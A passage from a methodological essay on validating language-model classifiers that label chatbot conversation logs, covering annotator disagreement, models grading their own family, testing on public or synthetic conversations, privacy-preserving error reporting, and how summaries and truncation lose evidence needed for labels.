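| First annotator: not completed | 15 | 7 | 51 |
| First annotator: partly | 1 | 12 | 30 |
| First annotator: completed | 1 | 7 | 130 |

The two annotators agreed on 62% of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.25. Most of the 51 conversations in the top right cell contained no real task. For example, the user might write only "Hi" and the chatbot would ask how it could help. One annotator labeled these conversations as not completed, and the other labeled them as completed. If a written rule had led both to use the first annotator's label for all 51, agreement would have been 82% and kappa about 0.68. Much of the disagreement therefore came from a gap in the instructions rather than careless reading.

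GPT-4o-mini's kappa was 0.29 with the first annotator and 0.12 with the second. By the human-agreement test, it was as good as a person when compared with the first annotator but worse with the second. Hicke and Tomlinson concluded that the label largely reflected whether the user had a concrete task. So more active users of Microsoft's Copilot may have had higher completion rates because they made more concrete requests, not because the chatbot served them better.

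A majority vote would have hidden this problem, because a third annotator's preferred reading would have decided a single reference label for every "Hi" conversation. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) explains that, more generally, an item can have several correct ratings, depending on how a rater interprets the instructions. Its examples include judgments of toxicity, helpfulness and factual accuracy. In the chat-log study, the majority applied a code to 191 messages, 70 of them by two votes to one.

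The ambiguity can come from the categories as well as the message. One engineering student asked why you couldn't apply drag force to a shear stress and then substitute the result. Neagu and colleagues had three people and 11 models label this question under several schemes. Under one scheme, all 14 chose "reason why". Under another, the three people chose three different categories, and the models split six to five between "procedural" and "cause".

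The majority label can also be wrong, so some of the errors counted against a classifier are errors in the reference labels. When Moore and colleagues reviewed disagreements afterward, they found a message in which the chatbot told a user that it felt their feet on the earth. Two of three annotators had said that the chatbot was not misrepresenting its abilities, but on reflection Moore and colleagues thought it probably was.

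### Labeling the values in a reply

Huang and colleagues began with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025. A classifier kept the 308,210 in which the replies relied more on interpretation than on facts, and human reviewers found the classifier 94% accurate on a sample. Claude then named the values the replies demonstrated. It found an average of four per conversation and 3,307 different values in all. Reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time.

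That figure measures only whether reviewers thought a proposed value fit the reply. It doesn't show whether they would have named the same value themselves, or whether Claude left out something more important. If several values fit a reply, reviewers can accept any of them.

This makes the frequencies hard to interpret. "Helpfulness" appears in 23.4% of the conversations, but a reviewer could probably accept that label for most replies that helped the user. The percentage may reflect how often Claude thought helpfulness was worth mentioning more than how often its replies were helpful. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpful behavior because its training emphasizes it, but add that familiarity with the principles behind the replies may also make Claude better at recognizing those principles. We can't tell these possibilities apart from the 98.8% acceptance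 rate. Asking reviewers to name the values before they see Claude's list would be a better test.

Huang and colleagues also used different standards for users and Claude. To protect privacy, they recorded users' values only when users stated them explicitly, but they also inferred Claude's values from its choices. They found no user values in 54.9% of conversations and no Claude values in only 1.4%. They attribute this gap to the different definitions, so it is not evidence that users care less about values.

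### Models that grade their own family

The values study used Claude to describe the behavior of Claude models. Grading that behavior raises a further problem, because if a model makes a mistake based on something false it learned, a related model may have learned the same thing and mark the reply as correct.

In the January *Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) had Claude judge whether Claude had completed users' tasks. The success rate was 67% in the consumer app and 49% for requests that businesses sent through Anthropic's programming interface. Within the app, it was 78% for everyday personal tasks and 61% for software development. Appel and colleagues compared Claude's labels for app conversations with a human researcher's on a small set that Anthropic had permission to read because the users had sent feedback. For business requests, they used internal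 and machine-written examples. They sought only "directional accuracy" and caution that none of the measures is exact.

The ranking of tasks may well be sound, but the success rates themselves are less certain. Shared mistakes would push the rates up, and the effect could be largest on hard problems, where Claude is most likely to miss an error. Success could therefore fall more steeply from easy to hard tasks than the published figures show. The gap between the app and business requests is also harder to interpret, because Claude sees the whole conversation in the app, including any corrections, but judges each business request from a single exchange.

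Direct evidence of favoritism is limited. Morabito and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored submissions produced with GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did on a five-point scale, and submissions produced with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The difference is consistent with favoritism but could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). GPT-5's scores also correlated less with people's on GPT submissions (0.18) than on Claude submissions (0.48), so generous scoring may not be the only problem. Using a labeling model from another company would reduce the risk of shared mistakes, though models from different companies can share mistakes too, as the "interface" example suggests.

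### Adjudication, several annotators and separate standards

In adjudication, annotators discuss their disagreements until they settle on one label. Two members of the chat-log team did this for every message the classifier had flagged as expressing suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent, and used only the confirmed messages in their results. This is practical for rare and serious categories, and it removes most false positives. It can't recover messages the classifier missed, so the confirmed counts are probably minimums.

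Discussion also helps when it uncovers a missing rule, as it could have for "Hi", but it helps less when a message supports two readings, because the final label may just reflect who argued better. Moore and colleagues had already completed three rounds of annotation and revision, cutting 53 codes to 28, before the test in which their annotators reached 0.613.

If several annotators label each item and their individual labels are kept, researchers can compare the classifier with a left-out annotator, as He and colleagues did, and see which items people dispute. He and colleagues also propose a summary score that gives disputed items less weight. In one set of ratings, the most disputed half of the items received only 17% of the weight. This weighting is reasonable for ranking models, but a published percentage covers every conversation, including the ambiguous ones.

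A third option is to report the result under each annotator's standard. The labels that Hicke and Tomlinson published make this possible. The table shows how many conversations each annotator considered completed for each of GPT-4o-mini's labels.

| GPT-4o-mini's label | Completed, first annotator | Completed, second annotator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completed | 60 of 78 (77%) | 79 of 83 (95%) |
| Partly completed | 53 of 87 (61%) | 74 of 92 (80%) |
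| Not completed | 25 of 93 (27%) | 77 of 98 (79%) |

Suppose that GPT-4o-mini labels 85% of a corpus as completed, 5% as partly completed and 10% as not completed. The completion rate is about 71% by the first annotator's standard (0.85 × 77% + 0.05 × 61% + 0.10 × 27%) and about 93% by the second's. The 22-point gap arises because the annotators define a completed task differently. Publishing both figures lets readers choose the definition that suits their question, and researchers can check whether a trend or group difference appears under both definitions.

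## Testing a classifier when nobody may read the logs

Comparing a classifier with human annotators requires people to read conversations, and companies restrict access to the conversations whose labels matter most. Chatterji and colleagues state that nobody on their team saw a user's message. Their software did not display message text, so that researchers could not open it by accident. At Anthropic, a few employees may read conversations for limited purposes, such as enforcing the usage policy. Researchers therefore test a classifier on other conversations and assume that it performs about as well on the real logs.

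### From the test to the logs

This is the transport assumption: error rates measured on one set of conversations also hold on another. For a single category, the full argument is:

1. The substitute conversations have correct reference labels.
2. On those conversations, the classifier had a certain sensitivity and specificity.
3. There were enough conversations that chance had little effect on these figures.
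4. The researchers ran the same model and prompt on the logs and prepared the text in the same way.
5. Members of the category are as easy to recognize in the logs as in the test, and non-members are as easy to exclude.
6. The classifier therefore has about the same sensitivity and specificity on the logs.

Researchers can check the third and fourth premises without opening a conversation. The fourth is easy to break by accident. For example, if OpenAI's test messages skipped Privacy Filter, the test would miss any errors the filter causes.

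The fifth premise is the hardest to check, because a direct check would require reading the logs.

### Public conversations

Chatterji and colleagues tested the model on WildChat and report that its labels correlated highly with those of people given the same prompt. According to the blog post *What the Methodology Really Tells Us*, which draws on the study's appendix, the test used 149 conversations. Agreement among the human annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for interaction quality, the label for whether the user seemed satisfied.

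A kappa of 0.13 is very low, though part of the reason may be that most users express neither satisfaction nor dissatisfaction. Even so, the test gives little support to the study's finding that good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones by July 2025. OpenAI did not publish the prompt for this classifier, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

The sample is also small for 24 topics. If a classifier is right on 90% of 149 randomly chosen conversations, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, which may be good enough for an overall figure. But if programming were as common in WildChat as in ChatGPT (4.2%), the sample would contain about six programming conversations, and misclassifying one more of them would change the measured sensitivity for that topic by about 17 points. Relationships and Personal Reflection, at 1.9%, would have about three conversations.

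Chatterji and colleagues also labeled 100,000 WildChat messages and released the results. Anyone can read and label some of those messages, then calculate the error rates for a particular topic. This could make the test much larger, but it would still measure errors on WildChat, not ChatGPT.

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) later reused the prompts on Australian conversations in WildChat without a new human check, on the grounds that the earlier study had already validated them. This use is in one respect safer than the original, because the test conversations also came from WildChat. But error rates depend on both the prompt and the model, so a researcher who runs the same prompt on a different model needs a new test, even on the same corpus.

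### When the mix of conversations changes

A classifier's accuracy depends on which conversations it labels, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a classifier for work-related messages has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. If work makes up a share *p* of the messages, then

accuracy = 0.70 × *p* + 0.95 × (1 − *p*)

The table applies this formula to four published work shares. The WildChat share comes from a Washington Post count of 458 queries, which the programmer Simon Willison reports in *What do people really ask chatbots?* The share for business requests to Claude comes from Appel and colleagues. The sources define work differently and the error rates are invented, so the table illustrates only how large the effect can be.

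| Conversations | Work share | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| WildChat | 15% | 91% |
| ChatGPT, June 2025 | 27% | 88% |
| ChatGPT, June 2024 | 47% | 83% |
| Business requests to Claude, November 2025 | 74% | 77% |

Researchers who tested this classifier on WildChat would report that 9% of its labels were wrong, but on business requests 23% would be wrong. On ChatGPT messages, its accuracy would have risen by five percentage points in a year without any improvement in the classifier. Publishing sensitivity and specificity is therefore more useful than publishing accuracy alone, because readers can use them to estimate accuracy for their own mix of conversations.

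In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson tested GPT-4o-mini's task-completion labels against the judgments of two annotators. In a sample balanced across the model's three labels, the model agreed with the first annotator on 52% of conversations and with the second on 39%. They then weighted the results to match the distribution of the model's labels in the whole corpus, where "completed" is far more common. Estimated agreement rose to 72% with the first annotator and 81% with the second. It rose more for the second because that annotator had agreed with nearly all of the model's "completed" labels.

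Sensitivity and specificity can change as well, because a category includes both easy and hard cases. The many Midjourney requests that Tamkin and colleagues found in WildChat are probably easy cases. Suppose a classifier for creative requests finds 99% of these formulaic requests but only 75% of other creative requests. If Midjourney requests are 60% of the creative requests in the test corpus and 5% of those in the logs, its sensitivity is

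- in the test: 0.60 × 99% + 0.40 × 75% = 89%
- in the logs: 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 75% = 76%

The classifier treats each kind of request exactly as before, but it now misses more than twice as many of the members. Performance does vary between kinds of content. Morabito and colleagues reported a kappa about twice as high for outreach messages as for their other two tasks.

If researchers can identify the kinds of request in both corpora, they can measure sensitivity for each kind and weight the results by that kind's share of the logs. This corrects for differences in how common each kind is, but not for differences within a kind. For example, ordinary creative requests in the logs may be harder to recognize than those in WildChat, perhaps because users write shorter messages or refer to attached files.

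Even for a public corpus, the mix of topics can be uncertain. The Washington Post counted 7% of its 458 WildChat queries as coding, whereas Tamkin and colleagues put coding at 15% to 25% of conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Sampling error is too small to explain this gap, so the two counts probably reflect different definitions or methods.

### Synthetic conversations

Researchers can also have a model write the test conversations. This avoids the privacy problem and supplies reference labels, because researchers choose each conversation's category before the model writes it.

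For Clio's main test, Tamkin and colleagues listed 20 broad categories, such as financial planning and investment. A version of Claude trained to be helpful without the usual refusals proposed narrower subjects within each category. It also wrote user requests about those subjects, randomly varying the length, tone and language. Claude then continued each conversation as if it were answering a real user. This produced 19,476 conversations in 15 languages.

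Clio summarized and clustered the conversations, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 original categories. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful or unethical topics, divided into 18 categories, it was right for 84%.

Tamkin and colleagues give two explanations for the lower score. Claude may have been evasive both when it wrote the harmful conversations and when it processed them. Some categories, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices, also overlapped. Categories overlap in real logs too, which is a reason to expect lower accuracy on ordinary conversations.

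Model-written conversations are probably easier to label for two other reasons. Each one starts from a single subject, while a real user may move from a late payment to an accounting lesson in three messages. Claude also wrote the conversations it later summarized. If it associates certain wording with financial planning, it may use that wording when it writes about the subject and recognize it when it labels the result, whereas real users have no reason to favor that wording.

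The test also gave Clio the correct list of headings, which it doesn't have when it analyzes real traffic, so the 94% measures accuracy on an easier task. Tamkin and colleagues therefore repeated the test and let Clio create its own headings. They judged the results by inspection, because the new headings didn't match the old ones closely enough to calculate an accuracy. Clio put most questions about software development and about health under suitable headings. But it divided most of the conversations about books between a heading on literature and one on global issues in politics, culture and society, and it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

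Another option is to alter real text. Tamkin and colleagues did this to test the model that screens Clio's published descriptions for private information. They took real cluster descriptions that were safe to publish and inserted fictional private details into some of them, which gave 630 unsafe and 607 safe examples. The model classified 98% correctly. These examples resemble real descriptions more closely than wholly invented ones would, but a detail inserted on purpose may be easier to notice than one that slips through by accident.

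Invented conversations are also useful for finding particular faults. *What the Methodology Really Tells Us* presents one that is entirely about work except for a casual last message. A classifier using OpenAI's published prompt labeled it as not work-related. Because the prompt is for classifying the last message, OpenAI may have intended this result, but a reader who wanted to know how many conversations concern work would consider it an error. One such example shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it occurs in real traffic.

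### Limited review by staff

A company can let a few authorized employees read a small number of real conversations. If they choose these at random from the logs being classified, the company largely no longer needs the transport assumption, which is that the classifier's error rates on other data also hold for those logs.

Tamkin and colleagues tested each stage of Clio. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these errors were subtle. For example, a cluster about analyzing business case studies might include a request to analyze a stock that wasn't part of a case study.

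The 3% figure is an average over 183 clusters, 83 of which came from conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, so it gives flagged content much more weight than that content has in ordinary traffic. Anthropic could correct this by weighting the two groups separately.

A larger limitation is that the review measured precision, not sensitivity. Suppose a cluster about debugging contains 100 conversations, of which 97 belong there. Another 50 debugging conversations are in a cluster about web development, where they also fit. Reviewers would find a 3% error rate in the first cluster and perhaps no errors in the second. But anyone using the first cluster to count debugging conversations would find only 97 of 147, or 66%. Tamkin and colleagues warn that several clusters may describe the same behavior.

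When reviewers read only the items a classifier has flagged, they cannot tell how many it missed. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) examined paid online workers who used ChatGPT on their tasks. One classifier identified tasks that explicitly prohibited AI. The validation sample contained too few of these prohibitions to test the label, so the researchers read all 73 AI-assisted submissions that the classifier had flagged as breaking one. They confirmed 61, a precision of 83.6%, and acknowledged that they could not measure missed prohibitions this way.

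To find missed cases, someone has to read conversations the classifier did not flag, and many of them if the category is rare. If a category makes up 1% of conversations and the classifier misses a fifth of its members, only about 2 in every 1,000 conversations are missed cases. An employee with permission to read 1,000 unflagged conversations would find about two, which is too few to estimate the classifier's sensitivity.

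When researchers can read only a few conversations, they may be tempted to use the same ones to refine the classifier's prompt and to test it. This overestimates performance, because the wording they keep did best on those conversations partly by luck. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) avoided this by refining its classifier on one labeled set and testing it on another. Two internal reviewers labeled the conversations without seeing the classifier's answers. The classifier's kappa against their consensus was 0.743, with nearly identical results on both sets, so the refinement probably did not fit the prompt to quirks of the first set.

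### Comparisons that need no reading

A company can compare two classifiers on the real logs without anyone seeing a conversation. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they seemed. Across clusters of these conversations, the average score had a correlation of 0.71 with the share that Anthropic's existing safety classifiers flagged.

The disagreements were more useful than the correlation. The safety classifiers flagged many requests for résumé advice, possibly because résumés contain a lot of personal information, and many conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes that Claude rated as concerning. These results show where to look for errors, but not which classifier is right. Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's scores as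 correct because they had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human scores on 200 conversations. If both classifiers miss the same kind of harmful request, the comparison won't reveal it.

Researchers can also compare labels with statistics from outside the logs. Appel and colleagues had Claude estimate how many years of education a person would need to understand each user's prompt. They averaged these estimates by occupation and found that the averages correlated with the share of US workers in each occupation who hold a bachelor's degree. In earlier work on productivity, Claude's estimates of how long software engineering tasks take also correlated with the time people had spent on them.

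A correlation like this supports the ranking of occupations but not the level of the estimates. If Claude's estimate for every prompt were two years too low, the correlation would be the same. Appel and colleagues caution that Claude may somewhat underestimate the education that many tasks need. The published chart also averages the data into 20 groups, which hides how far individual occupations are from the general pattern.

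The comparison could also succeed with poor labels if Claude recognizes a prompt as legal work and gives it a high number because lawyers have many years of education, without considering how difficult that prompt is. The labels would still agree with the official data across occupations, but they would be useless for comparing one legal prompt with another.

User feedback is a closer check because it comes from the same conversations. Chatterji and colleagues compared their interaction-quality labels with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that some ChatGPT users give. Messages labeled Asking did better than other messages on both measures. User ratings are valuable here because an annotator has to guess whether the user was satisfied.

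But it supports few conclusions about the overall level of satisfaction. People who click a rating button may feel more strongly than those who don't. The classifier also depends on the user's next message, so it can't label a bad answer if the user leaves without responding. The ratio of good to bad interactions could therefore be too high even if the classifier labeled every user reply correctly.

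### Conversations that users agree to share

Anthropic also uses user feedback to test classifiers, because the feedback comes with permission to read the conversation. Appel and colleagues checked Claude's labels on a small set of these transcripts and revised or discarded the classifiers that did poorly. For task success, labels from a simple prompt matched human ratings better than labels from a detailed one. They also found that asking Claude to reason before answering substantially improved only three measures, including its estimates of how long a task would take, so they dropped this step from the others.

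These transcripts come from the same app as the conversations Appel and colleagues wanted to label, so they are closer substitutes than WildChat. But users who send feedback may be reacting to an obvious success or failure, which would make task success easier to judge than usual. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that the test conversations are not fully representative.

When researchers can read the conversations they are studying, they can learn which way a classifier errs. For *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), one of the researchers labeled about 50 conversations from each country without seeing the model's answers. The classifier that separated work, coursework and personal use was right for 88% of them, with a kappa of 0.82. Another classifier found most of the Expressing conversations but also put some Asking and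 Doing conversations in that category because users had revealed something about themselves. The researchers therefore treat their estimate of the share of Expressing conversations as a noisy upper bound.

Moore and colleagues could likewise read all the chat histories they studied, so they could confirm each message flagged for suicidal thoughts. Neither study's error rates automatically apply to other people's conversations.

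A company could ask a random sample of users for permission to read a recent conversation. How much this would help depends on how many agree. Suppose 10% agree, and the classifier is right for 90% of their conversations. Without assumptions about the other users, its accuracy over the whole sample could be anywhere from 9% to 99%. If 80% agreed, the range would be 72% to 92%. The true figure is unlikely to be near the bottom of either range, but people with the most sensitive conversations are the most likely to refuse, and the classifier's accuracy may differ on those conversations.

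The company could at least compare conversations from users who agreed to have them read with conversations from users who refused, using features that don't require reading, such as length, language and the classifier's labels. A large difference would be a reason to weight the results or to distrust them. Similar averages would be reassuring, but the two groups' conversations could still differ in how hard they are to label.

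### Publishing error rates without publishing conversations

Someone inside the company can label a random sample and release only the resulting table of errors, so outsiders don't need to read the logs. OpenAI already has a comparable arrangement for data on users' occupations. Chatterji and colleagues analyzed them in a data clean room, a system that let them run only approved calculations and hid results for groups of fewer than 100 users.

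That threshold could hide much of the result of a small test. The tutoring classifier's table covered 1,000 messages, and three of its four cells contained 80, 45 and 20 messages. If each message came from a different user, the clean room would withhold all three cells. The company would need to label at least 5,000 messages to expect 100 in the smallest cell.

Differential privacy is an alternative that doesn't require a minimum group size. It adds random noise to the published numbers so that any given result is almost equally likely whether or not one person's data is included. Smaller values of the parameter *ε* give stronger protection. If each user contributes at most one message to a table of counts, adding Laplace noise with scale 1/*ε* to each count is enough. This noise has a standard deviation of √2/*ε*.

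With *ε* = 1, the typical noise is about 1.4 messages per cell. For the tutoring classifier, whose sensitivity was 80 out of 100, this adds about 1.2 percentage points of uncertainty (one standard deviation). The uncertainty from having only 100 tutoring messages is 4 points, more than three times as much. A company could therefore publish useful error rates with a formal privacy guarantee if employees were allowed to read and label the sample.

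The guarantee of differential privacy is harder to apply to systems that produce written descriptions. For this reason, Tamkin and colleagues say, they relied on several practical safeguards in Clio, such as minimum cluster sizes, and tested them empirically. Google researchers have since built Urania, a system that groups and describes chatbot conversations under differential privacy.

Differential privacy limits what the output reveals about a person but does not affect whether the labels are right. If a classifier counts 12,500 tutoring requests in 100,000 messages when there are 10,000, adding noise of one or two messages leaves the error at about 2,500. A private pipeline's labels therefore still need to be compared with reference labels, either on conversations from its own logs or on substitutes. Using substitutes relies on the transport assumption.

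## What is lost when conversations are shortened before labeling

Classifiers often work from less than the full conversation. Companies remove personal details, cut long messages or replace the whole exchange with a short summary, partly for privacy and partly because models may label long texts less reliably. Any of these steps can remove the evidence that a label depends on.

### Why later steps can't restore what a summary omits

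The summary of the invented conversation mentioned only the supplier email and left out the accounting lesson. Suppose 100 conversations have that same summary, and 20 of them also contained a lesson. A classifier that reads only the summary can't tell those 20 from the other 80. If it labels all 100 as tutoring, it is wrong about 80, and if it labels none as tutoring, it is wrong about 20. Its expected accuracy on these conversations therefore can't exceed 80%, however capable the model is.

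To state this formally, let *Y* be the correct label, *C* the conversation, *S* the summary and *L* the classifier's label. The summarizer sees only the conversation and the classifier sees only the summary, so information about the correct label passes along a chain:

*Y* → *C* → *S* → *L*

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, states that no step in such a chain can add information about its starting point:

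*I*(*Y*; *L*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*)

The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *S*) measures how much knowing the summary reduces uncertainty about the correct label. It equals *I*(*Y*; *C*) only if the summary keeps everything in the conversation that is relevant to that label. The same summary can therefore be sufficient for one category but not for another. For example, the summary of the email conversation is enough to label it as writing but not as tutoring.

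The inequality limits the best possible classifier, and real classifiers fall short of that limit. A long conversation contains a lot of irrelevant text that may distract a model, so a summary can improve the labels even though it contains less information.

Evidence from other kinds of text is mixed. *Efficient Scientific Full Text Classification* (2025) tested classifiers on whole scientific papers and on sentences that a language model had selected as relevant. Using only the selected sentences raised the F1 score of PubMedBERT, a small model for biomedical text, from 0.425 to 0.457, but lowered the score of the larger Llama 3.1 8B from 0.272 to 0.228. PubMedBERT can process only a short text at once, so the selection may have helped it mainly by making the relevant sentences fit.

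*Parthenon Law* (2026) gave an AI agent summaries of the documents in legal cases. Gains and losses roughly canceled out. The largest losses came on tasks such as extracting and comparing facts, where the agent relied on the summary instead of using it to decide where to look in the document. A summary is probably safer when the classifier can also read the original.

### What Clio's summaries keep

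Clio's summaries have at most two sentences, and the prompt begins those about the user's request with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to". The length limit and this opening leave little room for a second, unrelated request.

The WildChat examples that Tamkin and colleagues published show smaller changes too. One user wanted a caption for a video on why small businesses should use video marketing, but "video marketing" became "digital marketing" in the summary, so anyone counting requests about video would miss it. Another user pasted a question about the American colonists that ended with "(1 Point)", a strong sign of graded schoolwork. The summary kept the multiple-choice format but dropped the point value.

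Summaries can also add to what the user said. One user asked for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real" without naming any. The summary lists examples such as money, beauty and moral values, which presumably came from the chatbot's reply. A classifier meant to find users who raise moral questions could count this conversation by mistake.

Clio's ban on proper nouns in summaries should make it hard to count requests about a particular company, politician or program. But the published summaries mention Minecraft and England, so the model doesn't always follow the ban. A count of Minecraft conversations based on the summaries would therefore depend partly on how often the model broke the ban.

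Reviewers judged whether 200 summaries accurately reflected their conversations. Half of the conversations were a random sample, and the other half came from those whose last turn Anthropic's safety systems had flagged as potentially harmful. The reviewers judged 93% of the summaries accurate for the random conversations and 98% for the flagged ones. With 100 conversations in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

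Of the 100 summaries reviewed, 93% were accurate, but the rate may be much lower for long conversations, where most of the omissions occurred. If 20 of the 100 random conversations were long and covered several topics, and all seven inaccurate summaries came from those 20, then 35% of the summaries of long conversations would be inaccurate. Reviewers could also accept a summary that left out a brief request. The review therefore doesn't measure sensitivity for any particular category. Clio's synthetic test was also unlikely to reveal such omissions, because each of its conversations started from a single subject.

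### Why harmful requests are more likely to survive

Tamkin and colleagues noticed that when a summary left out some of a user's requests, it usually focused on the more harmful ones. The prompt encourages this by telling Claude to be specific about potentially harmful conversations because monitoring requires it.

If summaries mention harmful requests more reliably than other requests, they can make harmful requests look relatively more common, even if every summary is true. Suppose 1,100 conversations each contain a coding request and one other request, which is for a translation in 1,000 of them and harmful in 100. Each summary mentions only the harmful request if there is one, and otherwise mentions either the coding or the translation request, equally often. Harmful requests then make up 1 in 11 of the requests in the summaries, compared with 1 in 22 in the conversations.

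| Request | Conversations that contain it | Summaries that mention it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coding | 1,100 | 500 |
| Translation | 1,000 | 500 |
| Harmful | 100 | 100 |

Harmful requests make up 4.5% of all requests (100 of 2,200) but 9.1% of those mentioned in the summaries (100 of 1,100). Translation requests are ten times as common as harmful ones in the conversations but only five times as common in the summaries. The 9.1% is still correct as the share of conversations that contain a harmful request. It would be misleading as the share whose main purpose was harmful, because some users who made a harmful request may have spent most of the conversation on code.

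Giving priority to harmful requests makes sense when the goal is to find misuse. Summarizing doesn't affect Clio's scores for how concerning a conversation seems, because Claude assigns them after reading the transcript rather than the summary.

### Labeling the same conversations from both versions

The most direct way to measure the loss is to label the same conversations twice, once from the full text and once from a summary. *From Images to Tasks* (2026) did this for 200 sessions in which people used a chatbot with images. Two people and GPT-4o-mini labeled the capabilities each session required. The people's labels from the full conversations matched their labels from the summaries with an F1 of 0.73. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.85 with the conversations and 0.80 with the summaries.

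The study concludes that the summaries preserve the information needed to label capabilities. The result for GPT-4o-mini supports this, although 200 sessions are too few to rule out a somewhat larger loss. The human result is harder to interpret because people may also change their labels when they read the same conversation twice. Measuring how often they do this would show how much of the disagreement the summaries caused. The researchers also had no access to the images, so they couldn't check what the image summaries had left out.

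*Mitigating Semantic Drift* (Kumar, Rajawat and Ntoutsi, 2025) used a similar design for demonstrations of motivational interviewing, a counseling style that draws out a client's own reasons for change. Experts scored each session from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including empathy. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek then summarized 34 of the sessions, and annotators scored the summaries on the same scales. Kappa between annotators was only 0.50 on a shared set of 15 sessions, so the two sets of scores would differ somewhat even if the summaries lost nothing.

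In one session, a patient with a sore throat comes to ask for antibiotics, and also worries about infecting the children and requests a sick note. ChatGPT's summary is several paragraphs long and covers the sick note, but doesn't mention the antibiotics or the children. A classifier that counted requests for antibiotics from such summaries would miss this one.

In the same summary, ChatGPT wrote that the session lacked empathy. Anyone who scores empathy from the summary is largely repeating that judgment. The two sets of scores could therefore agree closely because ChatGPT judged empathy as the experts did, even if the summary left out the evidence.

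### A single turn in a long conversation

Summaries are most likely to lose something that happens only once in a long conversation. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how many key facts 28 models kept when they summarized 1,800 conversations between people. GPT-5 kept 82% overall and GPT-4.1-nano 43%. GPT-4o-mini kept 69% of key facts from everyday chats, which averaged about 160 words, but 28% from meetings, which averaged about 7,700. Invented facts were much less common than omitted ones. For every model, the conversations supported an average of at least 91% of what the summaries stated.

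Chatbot logs could give different results. The summaries in Zhou and colleagues' study had no length limit, so two-sentence summaries would probably keep less. They also counted only facts considered important, and a summary is probably less likely to mention a passing remark than an important fact.

Suppose a user asks for medical advice in one turn of a 40-turn conversation about something else, and *m* is the chance that the summary mentions it. If it does, the classifier applies the medical label 95% of the time. If it doesn't, the classifier still applies the label 1% of the time by mistake. Its sensitivity for such conversations is then

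sensitivity = 0.95 × *m* + 0.01 × (1 − *m*)

| Chance that the summary mentions the request | Sensitivity |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 60% | 57% |
| 80% | 76% |

A 30% chance is close to GPT-4o-mini's result for meetings, and 80% is close to GPT-5's. At 30%, the classifier finds fewer than a third of these conversations, even though it labels the summaries almost perfectly. A test using only correctly labeled summaries would show a sensitivity of 95%.

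The same formula shows when summarizing raises sensitivity. If the classifier would find 85% of the requests by reading all 40 turns, summaries improve on that only if they include the request at least 89% of the time. If the classifier handles long text so poorly that it would find only 60%, summaries need to include the request only 63% of the time.

Researchers could instead divide the conversation into four parts of ten turns and summarize each. If this raised the chance that a summary mentions the request from 30% to 60%, sensitivity would rise from 29% to about 59%, including false positives from the other three parts. But a conversation with no medical request would have four chances of a false positive, and if these were independent, the false positive rate would rise from 1% to 3.9%. Researchers could avoid both the summary and the repeated chances of error by asking a model whether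 the full transcript contains a request for medical advice, but they would have to know in advance what they are looking for.

### Removing personal details

Names and places can be evidence for a label. Suppose a user asks what a president meant in yesterday's speech, using the president's name but not the word "speech". If a filter removes the name, the question could seem to be about a friend. Under OpenAI's categories, its label might then change from Specific Info to Relationships and Personal Reflection.

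Chatterji and colleagues state that Privacy Filter agreed substantially with human judgment in internal analyses, but they give no figures. Agreement about which details are personal also doesn't show whether removing them changes the labels. OpenAI could check this by labeling the same public conversations with and without the filter and counting how many labels change.

An ordinary human check can miss this kind of error. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, reviewers labeled conversations that had already gone through the privacy filter. If the filter had removed a decisive clue, both the reviewers and the classifier would have lacked it and could have chosen the same wrong label.

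### Cutting long messages and sampling single ones

Chatterji and colleagues truncated each message at 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words of English, because they were concerned that long inputs would make label quality vary. If a user pastes in a contract longer than this and then writes "translate this", the classifier receives only the contract and must guess whether the user wanted a translation, a summary or legal advice. The instruction is kept if the user writes it before the contract. Keeping the first and last 2,500 characters instead would preserve it in either position.

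Shortening may matter less when the labels are broad topics. *Beyond Token Limits* (2025) found that limiting long texts to 512 tokens, or about 380 words, did not significantly affect how well the Longformer model sorted them by topic. A document's topic usually recurs throughout the text, while an instruction may appear only once.

The limit of ten preceding messages can also remove necessary context. Suppose a user begins by asking the chatbot to play a job interviewer, and the researchers sample the 31st message, in which the user describes a personal weakness. The classifier receives only messages 21 to 31, so it might label the interview practice as personal reflection.

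Other studies leave out different parts of the conversation. *Safety Nudges* (2026) adapted OpenAI's topic categories to whole conversations but withheld the chatbot's replies, so that the labels would reflect what participants wanted. This stops a reply on an unrelated subject from changing the label, but a message like "yes, the second one" can't be understood without the reply before it. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), Microsoft's study of its workplace chatbot, used sampled prompts for its main analysis of users' intentions and entire conversations for its analysis of work activities. A difference between the two sets of results could therefore reflect the amount of text available.

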